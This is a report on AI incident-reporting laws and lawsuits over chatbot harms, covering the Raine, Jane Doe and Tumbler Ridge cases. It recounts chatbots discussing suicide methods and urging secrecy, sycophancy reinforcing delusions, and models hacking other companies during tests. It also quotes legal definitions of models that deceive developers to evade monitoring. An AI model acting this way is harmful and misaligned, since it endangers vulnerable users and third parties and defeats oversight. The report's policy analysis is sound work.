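- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaped control.
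- A developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt or killed.
- A model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

Members of the public can also report these incidents, but they won't see the companies' reports, which are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office will send the legislature and the governor an anonymized summary each year.

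New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), so a company that takes a month to decide has a month and three days to report it. Like California's law, the act is about catastrophes. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it. Legislators amended the act in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's, cutting the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

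A separate California law, SB 243, covers AI systems capable of "meeting a user's social needs" over repeated conversations, which probably includes ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. Since January 2026, operators have had to maintain a protocol for suicidal users that refers them to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many of these referrals they made and what their protocols are (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). The reports must not identify users, and the office will publish data from them.

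The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. A company may report a million because many of its users are suicidal or because its filter is oversensitive. It may report very few because its product is safe or because it fails to notice when users are in danger.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" much more broadly than the American laws do. One person's death, or serious harm to one person's health, is enough if an AI system led to it "directly or indirectly".

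The act contains two duties to report such incidents. The first applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. European legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules for most of these systems until December 2027. A general-purpose chatbot isn't normally high-risk. The second duty applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the rules for these models.

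A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the act.

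### One death under each law

Suppose a 16-year-old talks to a leading company's chatbot about suicide for several months. The chatbot sometimes gives him the number of a crisis line and sometimes discusses methods. He dies on 1 December 2026, and on 4 December his parents send the company his conversations.

| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Must the company report his death? |
|---|---|---|
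| California's SB 53 | Yes | No. One person died, and there was no weapon, cyberattack or loss of control |
| California's SB 243 | Partly. Yearly reports start in July 2027 | No. The company will report only its number of crisis referrals |
| New York's RAISE Act | No. It starts on 1 January 2027 | No, and a death in January would almost certainly fall outside it too |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Mostly postponed | No. The chatbot isn't a high-risk system |
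| EU rules for the most powerful models, with the code of practice | Yes | Probably, if he lived in the EU. The AI Office should hear by 14 December |

In California, the boy would appear in official figures only as part of a total. If the chatbot gave him the crisis number 20 times, the company would probably count those 20 referrals in its first report, as evidence that its protocol was working. The report would not show that he died. His parents can sue under SB 243 if the company broke that law, but they have to find out for themselves what happened.

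In Europe, the code's ten-day reporting deadline applies even if the company has only a reasonable suspicion that its model led to the death. But a company that expects to deny the link in court has a good reason not to write that suspicion down. The report would also be confidential, so the public might never learn of it, although a court could probably order the company to hand over its copy.

California's newest chatbot law does more to prevent such a death than to get it reported. The governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, in September 2026, with OpenAI's support. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that from July 2027, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat can either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line. They describe a weaker requirement than Lecher (2026), who reported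 in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies would have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. ChatGPT sometimes gave Adam crisis resources, according to his parents' complaint, but they still knew nothing about the conversations. A company could therefore comply with this part of the law without telling a child's parents about the threat.

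Adam's Law also requires independent audits of child safety. An earlier draft would have required every audit report to go to the state's Attorney General, who would have published a yearly report on them. In the final version, the Attorney General may request an audit report "for cause" and must keep it confidential, according to the official summary published by CalMatters (2026). The bill's authors also promised an incident reporting mechanism. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version describes this mechanism as a way for consumers to complain to the Attorney General, so the boy's parents could report his death but the company would not have to.

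A Virginia bill would have closed most of the gap. The version before the state's Senate in February 2026, the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 796* (2026), covered chatbots with at least 500,000 monthly users. If a user's death, suicide attempt or psychiatric emergency arose from conversations with the chatbot, the operator would have had to report it to the Attorney General within 15 days of learning of it. The report would have had to include the date the operator found out, which a court needs to know when it decides whether a company ignored a warning. In the example, the deadline would have been 19 December.

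### Drugs and self-driving cars

Drug companies have worked under a stricter rule for decades. If an American drug maker learns that a patient has died, been hospitalised or suffered another serious harm that the drug's label doesn't mention, it has 15 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration. It must do so whether or not it believes the drug was responsible. The report doesn't count as an admission that it was, so the company has less to fear from reporting promptly. Harms that the label already mentions go into regular summary reports.

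The FDA publishes much of this data, and it is often misleading. Many harms go unreported, news coverage causes a surge in reports, and nobody can calculate a rate of harm without knowing how many people took the drug. The reports are useful mainly for deciding what to investigate. If ten chatbot companies each knew of two deaths that followed the same kind of conversation, each company might attribute its two to chance, but a regulator that knew of all 20 would probably investigate.

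In 2021 the American road safety regulator introduced a similar rule for automated driving. Makers must report a serious crash if the system was switched on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, whoever was at fault. Since 2025 they have had five days to report the worst crashes. The regulator publishes the reports, although companies can keep some details secret.

The 30-second rule works because a crash is easy to notice and to time. A suicide may come weeks after the last conversation, and the company seldom hears about it. A regulator couldn't sensibly ask for a report on every suicide by someone who used ChatGPT, since there may be well over 1,000 a week even if the chatbot has no effect. But a rule could cover any death the company learns about if the user had discussed suicide with its chatbot in, say, the 30 days before. The company could check that in a few minutes, and it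 wouldn't have to decide what caused the death.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then killed herself. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI's automated system had flagged her account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI's leaders decided not to, and the company banned the account instead.

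OpenAI has confirmed that it banned the account without telling the police. Unnamed sources described the internal argument. If their description is accurate, staff gave the company's leaders a specific warning about an identified person, and the leaders had a remedy available that would have required almost nothing of them.

OpenAI said the conversations had not met its standard for calling the police, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It also said that reporting people too readily would invade their privacy and could distress young people and their families. This is a serious argument. Suppose 100 of ChatGPT's billion users are planning an attack, and a filter catches 90 of them but also flags one in every 100,000 of the others. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, more than 100 for each attacker it caught. Many would be novelists, teenagers showing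 off or people with frightening thoughts they would never act on, and a visit from armed police could seriously harm some of them.

But false alarms are mainly a problem when software works without human review. Employees had already read these conversations, and OpenAI had found them worrying enough to ban her. The ban did nothing to protect the people around her, and it didn't keep her off ChatGPT, because OpenAI later found that she had opened a second account.

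The police also had information that OpenAI lacked. After the shooting, they said officers had been to her home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned. Information was similarly divided at GM, where some engineers knew about the switch and others about the airbags. If OpenAI had called, the police would have known about both the conversations and the guns, though nobody can be sure that this would have prevented the shooting eight months later.

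OpenAI has since told the Canadian government that it has made its standard for contacting the police more flexible, and that it will set up a direct contact with Canadian police and get better at catching banned users who return. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules. In April Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. OpenAI's changes are voluntary, and none of the American laws above would have required a report before the shooting. Even Virginia's bill, which would make companies try to alert emergency services within 24 hours, applied to a user who "faces" an imminent risk of death and did not clearly cover one who threatens other people.

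OpenAI treats suicide differently. In August 2025 it said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. That policy is reasonable for adults, who may stop confiding in anyone if they expect the police to come. Privacy is a weaker reason for not telling a child's parents, and OpenAI began telling parents with linked accounts the following month.

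### The account that OpenAI restored

In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI under the name Jane Doe, alleging that the company banned a dangerous user and then let him back. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), concerns her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur who believed he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea. She alleges that GPT-4o encouraged his delusions and wrote dozens of clinical-sounding reports that portrayed her as abusive. He sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

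On 28 August 2025 OpenAI told him it was closing his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company rejected the appeal the same day. The next day it apologised, said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, and restored it. He then sent OpenAI's safety team several disordered emails. In one he linked to a ChatGPT report that rated Doe's behaviour and gave her full name. In another he said he was writing 215 scientific papers, so fast that he could not read them. OpenAI's replies dealt with his trouble logging in.

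Doe wrote to OpenAI herself on 13 November. She named the user, called him her stalker, explained how he was using ChatGPT against her and asked the company to ban him. A support employee answered the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling". She says she heard nothing more. The man went on to threaten her, and in January 2026 police arrested him on charges including assault with a deadly weapon and communicating bomb threats.

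The emails are the strongest part of the case. Doe has copies because the man secretly copied her in on his messages to OpenAI, and if they are genuine, they show the day the company received each warning. The rest is less certain, because Doe has never had direct access to the man's conversations. Her complaint says that the account contained conversations with titles such as "Violence list expansion" when an employee reviewed and restored it. But her evidence for those titles is a screenshot from late September, almost a month after the restoration, so the employee may never have seen them.

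OpenAI may also have been right to reverse the ban. The man's files were full of material about breathing and suffocation, which a filter for chemical weapons could easily misclassify. Even so, a reviewer who looked closely enough to rule out weapons might well have seen that he was ill. Doe's own report is much harder to explain away, because it came from the person in danger and did not depend on a filter.

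After Doe sued, OpenAI said it was reviewing the complaint and had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). It suspended them within about a day of being sued, which suggests that it could have done so in November. Doe is also suing Altman, but her evidence is about what the support and safety staff knew, and nothing in the emails she quotes indicates that he had heard of her or her stalker. If OpenAI had been required to log such reports and send the worst to a regulator, someone senior would probably have had to read hers.

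### Break-ins that companies disclosed

Companies sometimes report incidents when no law clearly requires it. In the summer of 2026, four leading developers acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

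Anthropic was frank in its public disclosure, concluding that its models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Because the disclosure was public, other developers could check their own tests for the same mistake. They could not have done so if Anthropic had instead sent a confidential report to an office in Sacramento.

Probably none of the incidents required such a report. As far as the public knows, nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Anthropic also said it found no attempt at concealment, so the part of SB 53 about deceptive models would not apply to its four cases.

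Voluntary disclosure is weak because the company chooses what to include. Anthropic's list of four incidents omits a separate one that British government testers reported. In October OpenAI said that it was still reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July attack, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Outsiders can't tell how many smaller incidents there were, or when OpenAI learned of them. The companies also had less choice about disclosing than it may seem, because an organisation that finds an intruder in its systems can go public itself. A family can't do this if they don't know what a chatbot told their son.

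The European Commission has not been satisfied with the companies' own accounts. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, and on 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as early as this month. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers these tests. If they are wrong, the Commission can demand internal documents and establish when each company knew what its models had done.

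None of the four companies appears to publish a count of the deaths or serious injuries it has learned of among its chatbot's users. OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in distress come closest, but they don't show how many were hurt.

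## What are courts deciding, and can lawsuits change the companies' choices?

As far as is known, no jury has yet decided whether a chatbot's maker must pay for a user's injury. Judges have mostly ruled on which court should hear each case and whether it can continue. The suits have multiplied, and *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) unofficially counted about 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI alone by mid-October 2026. Lawsuits can change how companies treat their customers, but compensation for individual victims will probably be too small to do so. State penalties and court orders to change a product are more likely to work.

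### The suits against OpenAI

The main group of private suits is in San Francisco. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 of them as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). One judge will handle the evidence and legal questions the cases share, while each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' breakdown of eight cases. Five of these are about deaths, including those of Adam Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. Jacob Irwin, one of the survivors, spent 63 days in hospital after coming to believe he had discovered how to travel faster than light, according to Tech Justice Law's *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*.

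OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, but Adam Raine's father and the bank representing Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it. Adams's son killed her and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoia. Opponents may have feared delay, because the order froze all 12 cases until a new judge took over. The court does not appear to have announced a trial date. Lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October and expect them to join the group (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

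The son's estate is also suing OpenAI in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg rejected OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause that suit because of the overlapping state case, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not rule on whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

In April a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account of Jane Doe's alleged stalker locked until a further hearing and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Doe says ChatGPT fed the man's delusions. OpenAI said it was first informed of the situation on 8 April, the day before she sued, and suspended the account then. If the emails in her complaint are genuine, she had told OpenAI the previous November. The logs should show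 what an OpenAI employee could have read before restoring the account in 2025.

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026, and it sued Sam Altman personally as well. The case went to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The Florida Attorney General had expressly disclaimed any federal claim, which helps keep a case in state court.

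On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. OpenAI faces similar accusations in all these state courts, and a win in one won't end the other cases.

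Bernard and Hendrix found that the states behind the eight October complaints share the same lawyers and that the complaints contain large identical passages, so they are not eight independent pieces of evidence. The complaints mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Fortune reported that the campaign group Common Sense Media said in October that some of that version's protections did not work as intended.

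Other developers face fewer suits. Kentucky sued Character.AI early in 2026 (Frances and Pierre, 2026). In March, the law firm Edelson PC filed what it calls the first wrongful death suit over Google's Gemini, on behalf of the father of a 36-year-old man who killed himself (Edelson PC, 2026).

### What the plaintiffs must prove about knowledge

A plaintiff can win most of these cases without proving that anyone knowingly accepted harm.

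| Claim | Who makes it | What they must prove about knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Users and families | Nothing |
| Failure to warn, under California's strict liability | Users and families | Scientists knew of the danger, or could have known, when the product was on sale |
| Negligence | Users and families | A reasonably careful company would have known of the danger |
| Punitive damages in California | Users and families | An officer, director or managing agent consciously disregarded a probable danger (or acted with fraud or oppression) |
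| An order to stop deceiving consumers | States | Usually nothing |
| Florida's penalties for willful deception | Florida | The defendant knew, or should have known, that the conduct was unfair or deceptive |

The last row could easily mislead people. Florida's consumer protection statute allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, but it defines "willful" to include conduct that the defendant merely should have known was wrong, which is closer to negligence than to knowledge. If a court finds that Altman willfully broke this law, headlines may say he knew he was deceiving people, even if the court found only that he should have known.

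The states also don't need to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. They can win by showing that OpenAI's statements about safety were likely to mislead parents. An executive who sincerely believed those statements could still lose, so such a verdict might not show that the executive knowingly told users something false.

Some of the private suits make much more serious allegations. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, says its October suits include claims of manslaughter and of deliberately encouraging suicide. The claim of deliberate encouragement will be very hard to prove against a company that trained its chatbot to give out crisis numbers.

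### Is ChatGPT a product?

OpenAI's first defence is that ChatGPT isn't a product. It argued this in federal court in three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If the court agrees, the plaintiffs can't use strict liability and will have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out, so the argument has a reasonable chance of succeeding.

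A related argument is that a chatbot's answers are speech, which the First Amendment protects. American courts are reluctant to treat words as defective goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what was safe to eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, because product liability law covers the physical book and not the ideas in it. The court worried that publishers would otherwise be afraid to print useful information.

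By contrast, in the best-known ruling on chatbots, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida refused in May 2025 to dismiss most of Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. The judge, Anne Conway, treated Character.AI's app as a product for claims about faults in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. The company had not persuaded her that words "strung together by an LLM" were protected speech (quoted in the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*).

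The ruling is a limited precedent for plaintiffs. Conway said only that she was not prepared to call the output speech at that stage, and she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. She also had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Other judges don't have to follow her, and no appeals court will review her decision because Garcia and four other families settled in January 2026. The terms are confidential and the defendants did not admit liability, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (2026).

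Conway's distinction between an app's faults and its ideas works well for a missing age check. It is harder to apply to sycophancy, because a flattering chatbot harms people through what it tells them. But OpenAI can measure how often a model endorses false beliefs and can change that rate by retraining the model. Sycophancy is therefore more like a brake that fails once in a thousand stops than like a single error in a mushroom book. OpenAI can fairly reply that a government shouldn't decide how agreeable a speaker may be. A court could avoid that problem by focusing on how the company tests its models and what it does for users in danger.

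### Misuse, crime and causation

OpenAI answered the Raines' suit in November 2025, calling Adam's death devastating but denying responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services and trusted people, and that he had broken the company's terms, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. It also said that he had been suicidal for years, had found information about suicide elsewhere, and had told ChatGPT that people he turned to for help ignored him.

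The argument about terms of use is the weakest of these. A maker generally has to guard against misuse that it can foresee, and OpenAI can't easily claim that it didn't foresee such conversations, because it had written instructions for how ChatGPT should talk to people in danger of suicide. Enforcing the terms would also have meant treating a boy's cry for help as a breach of contract.

The 100 referrals are a much better defence. They are strong evidence against the claim that OpenAI didn't care whether he lived, and a jury that has read only his parents' excerpts would need to see them. But if the Raines describe the rest of the logs accurately, ChatGPT also discussed methods with him and urged him not to let his family find out. In that case, the referrals also show that ChatGPT had detected the danger many times.

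In the Florida State University cases, OpenAI says that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information, could not have known what the gunman planned, and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence is good if ChatGPT only told him things he could have read in a gun manual. It would be weaker if ChatGPT encouraged him, as the suit alleges, because encouragement isn't factual information.

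The defence that OpenAI could not have known also depends on what its staff had seen. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI isn't a therapist, and courts may refuse to extend the duty to a company with a billion users. If a court does extend it, Doe's case would be a natural place to start, since she gave OpenAI her stalker's name and her own. The duty would be harder to apply to the Tumbler Ridge shooting because staff had identified a possible attacker but, as far as the public knows, no particular victim.

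Causation will probably decide many of the private suits. Suppose using a chatbot in a certain way makes suicide R times as likely. The share of suicides among these users that would not have happened without the chatbot is about (R − 1) / R. If R is 1.01, the chatbot is responsible for about one in 101 of those suicides. It is more likely than not that the chatbot caused a given user's death only if R is above 2. Nobody knows R for ChatGPT, and it might be below 1, so a family can't rely on statistics to win its case.

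Families have to rely on what happened to one person, and chat logs are unusually good evidence of that. California law also helps them, because a product only has to have been a substantial factor in the death, not the sole cause. OpenAI therefore can't defeat the claim by Adam's parents just by listing his other troubles. Lawyers for the family of Mathias Habib, who died at 15, seem to have prepared for the same defence. They say that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause. That rules out some other explanations, but teenagers often hide their distress, so it doesn't prove that ChatGPT was the cause.

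### Suing Altman personally

Altman is a defendant in the coordinated California cases and in Florida's and Texas's suits. Garcia sued Character.AI's founders too. Under the usual rule, an executive is liable for a company's wrongs only if the plaintiff proves that he took part in them, directed them or approved them.

The Florida Attorney General wrote the complaint to fit that rule. It alleges that Altman "actively and personally participated" in the conduct and that he controlled, approved and ratified it. But the state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It pleads everything else "upon information and belief", which means it thinks the allegations are true but doesn't claim to have seen the events itself. Altman's invitation to hold him accountable for ChatGPT's moral rules will help the state, but accepting responsibility in an interview doesn't prove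 that he approved a particular release. To prove that, Florida needs launch records, messages or a witness to the decision.

Altman might not pay much himself even if he loses. Delaware law lets a corporation pay an officer's legal bills and, in suits like these, the damages, if he acted in good faith and reasonably believed he was serving the company's interests. A personal suit may still affect how an executive behaves, because he has to answer questions under oath about his own decisions. An executive who expects this has a reason to ask for the test results before approving a release, but also a reason to avoid putting his doubts in writing.

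A company can't pass on a criminal conviction in the same way. Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI by May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). A conviction would require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, so the attorney general would need stronger evidence than the civil complaint contains.

### The social media cases

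Plaintiffs have a recent model in New Mexico's case against Meta. On 24 March 2026 a jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). The jury imposed a $375 million penalty. State law allows up to $5,000 for each willful violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children*, so the penalty would represent 75,000 violations at the maximum rate. The state had asked for at least $2 billion. Meta said it would appeal, and the jury left a separate public nuisance claim to a judge.

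The next day a Los Angeles jury decided *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the first of three test cases from a group of about 1,600 plaintiffs in California. The plaintiff had used YouTube since she was six and said that features such as endless scrolling had made her anxious and depressed. The jury found Meta and Google negligent, awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70% of the total. The trial judge upheld the verdict in June, and both companies appealed.

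That verdict matters more to AI companies than its size suggests. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so the jury must have found this kind of fault in how a technology company designed an app. The plaintiffs in San Francisco want a jury to find the same about ChatGPT.

In August, 29 states took Meta to trial in Oakland, seeking around $200 billion (Associated Press, 2026). Meta settled during the trial. It must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion only if other platforms agree to similar payments and safety terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). The deal ended claims by 47 states, Ortutay and Chan reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta must also limit how long young people can scroll and stop them from switching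 off certain safety settings without a parent's consent. Meta denied the allegations, and the settlement needed a judge's approval, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $16.7 Billion in Social Media Case* (2026).

The extra $4.9 billion is a clever way to deal with less careful rivals. Meta pays it only if its competitors accept similar limits, so the states have a financial reason to bind those competitors too. A settlement with one AI company could include the same clause.

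Lawyers can reuse much of the strategy from the social media lawsuits against AI companies. Lawyers in those cases sue over a product's design instead of individual posts, because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects websites from liability for what their users publish. They also use consumer protection laws, whose penalties add up with each violation. They try a few test cases first, so that both sides learn how much juries might award in the rest. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which was founded to sue social media companies, now represents several of the families suing OpenAI.

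Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argues that there is no real line between a platform's design and its content, because deciding how to present other people's posts is a publisher's editorial decision. If the appeals courts agree with him, the plaintiffs suing OpenAI will lose part of the legal approach they are following. But OpenAI would find it harder than Meta to blame its users for the content, because ChatGPT writes its own answers.

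### When it is cheaper to pay than to fix

The $375 million penalty in New Mexico was a tiny part of Meta's $201 billion revenue in 2025, as Fortune (2026) noted. At that rate, Meta takes in $375 million in about 16 hours. Its shares were up 5% in after-hours trading following the verdict, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so investors were evidently not alarmed.

Suppose a fault in a chatbot does $500 million of harm a year, and fixing it would cost the company $200 million a year. The fix is worth making. But suppose victims recover only one dollar in ten, because most never learn what the chatbot said, can't prove that it caused the harm, or don't sue. The fix would then save the company only $50 million a year in damages, so a company that cares only about profit won't make it.

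Courts can correct this by making the company pay more in the cases that victims win.

| Damages in successful cases | What the company saves by fixing the fault | Does it pay to fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the harm | $50 million | No |
| Twice the harm, as in *K.G.M.* | $100 million | No |
| Five times the harm | $250 million | Yes |
| Ten times the harm | $500 million | Yes |

This fix saves the company money only if damages are more than four times the harm. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued for a general rule that courts should divide the harm by the chance that the company has to pay for it. If that chance is one in ten, total damages should be ten times the harm. The company then expects to pay for all the harm it does, so it will make any fix that costs less than the harm it prevents. With a smaller multiple, it could still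 skip worthwhile fixes, such as one that costs $400 million and prevents $500 million of harm. A larger multiple could make it spend $600 million to prevent the same harm, or withdraw a product that does more good than harm.

Polinsky and Shavell's rule doesn't fit the law very well. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A total of ten times the harm is just within that limit, because the punitive part would be nine times the compensation. But if victims recovered only one dollar in 50, the rule would require a total of 50 times the harm, which is far above the limit. California also reserves punitive damages for conduct such as malice, while the rule would sometimes punish a malicious company that always gets caught less than an honest one whose harms are hard to trace. Many people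 would find that unjust, even if it prevented more injuries.

Nobody knows what share of chatbot harm companies pay for. It is probably small, because a family may never see the conversations and the illness often has several causes. If all 80 or so suits against OpenAI ended with an award the size of K.G.M.'s, the total would be about $480 million, less than 0.1% of the $850 billion at which Florida's complaint says investors value the company. Chat GPT Is Eating the World argues that legal liabilities could bankrupt OpenAI. Private suits at this scale seem unlikely to do that, though very large state penalties or losses in its copyright cases could make bankruptcy more likely.

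State suits can make up much of the difference because the penalties don't depend on how many victims come forward. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in the state are under 13. If a court counted 30,000 such children as one willful violation each, the maximum penalty in Florida alone would be $300 million. But a penalty changes a company's later choices only if executives expect another one for repeating the conduct. Meta's settlement averages about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of its 2025 revenue, which the company may regard as a tolerable cost of business.

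Judges can also order a company to make the fix even if it wouldn't save the company money. The restrictions on young people's scrolling may therefore change Meta's behaviour more than the payments do. Court orders also carry risks, because a judge knows less about a product than the engineers who built it. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, reported that the eight states want orders that change how ChatGPT works and that bar OpenAI from developing AI that can improve itself unless it meets safety conditions. A state court can sensibly order a company to check its users' ages or alert parents to a suicide threat, but it is much less able to judge whether a method of training AI is safe.

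Companies have already changed some things under pressure from lawsuits. Character.AI announced its suicide helpline pop-up the week Garcia sued, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after the Raines sued. Neither company had lost a case, so embarrassment and the fear of more suits seem to have mattered more than any damages. Both pressures work best when the public can easily understand the harm. A death connected to months of alarming messages gets more attention than a thousand users becoming slightly more isolated.

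### Insurance, secrecy and research

Insurance can weaken the incentive that damages create. If an insurer pays the $50 million in the example and charges the same premium whatever the company does, the company saves nothing by fixing its chatbot. Premiums that rise with risk would restore that incentive, if insurers are willing to cover AI claims.

California doesn't let insurers cover punitive damages or losses from a policyholder's willful acts. If plaintiffs prove that executives deliberately hurt people, the insurer may refuse to pay, leaving the company to cover the damages itself. That is good for deterrence, and OpenAI could afford it, but a family suing a small companion-app company might recover more by proving negligence. Plaintiffs with the best evidence that executives knowingly caused harm may therefore have a reason not to stress it.

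Confidential settlements cause a different problem by keeping evidence secret. Garcia's family was spared a trial about a dead child's private messages and received its money without years of appeals. But the public never learned what Google and Character.AI knew, and the next family must start without whatever documents Garcia's lawyers had found. Social media companies have settled this way too. In May 2026, Meta settled with a Kentucky school district shortly before trial, after Snap, YouTube and TikTok had settled, and the court filing did not disclose Meta's terms, according to Claims Journal (2026). Secrecy probably lowers the share of harm for which companies pay, since victims who don't know what others have proved are less likely to sue.

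Even a public settlement can keep evidence out of court. Lawyers in the Oakland trial had expected to call Mark Zuckerberg, but the settlement came before he testified. He had already testified in Los Angeles in February, but the states would have asked their own questions. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), so he may still have to answer such questions.

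Lawsuits may also discourage companies from studying harm. OpenAI's count of users in distress has helped researchers, but it also helps anyone trying to show that the company knew about suicidal users. A cautious lawyer might advise against publishing another count, or against making one. Viscusi's experiments suggest that such caution is reasonable, since jurors more often punished companies that had weighed risk against cost.

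The law partly reduces this problem by making ignorance a poor defence. Negligence, failure to warn and Florida's definition of "willful" all cover dangers that a company should have discovered. But punitive damages make the problem worse because they depend on what managers actually knew. California stops plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement as proof of negligence, but its courts don't apply that rule to strict liability.

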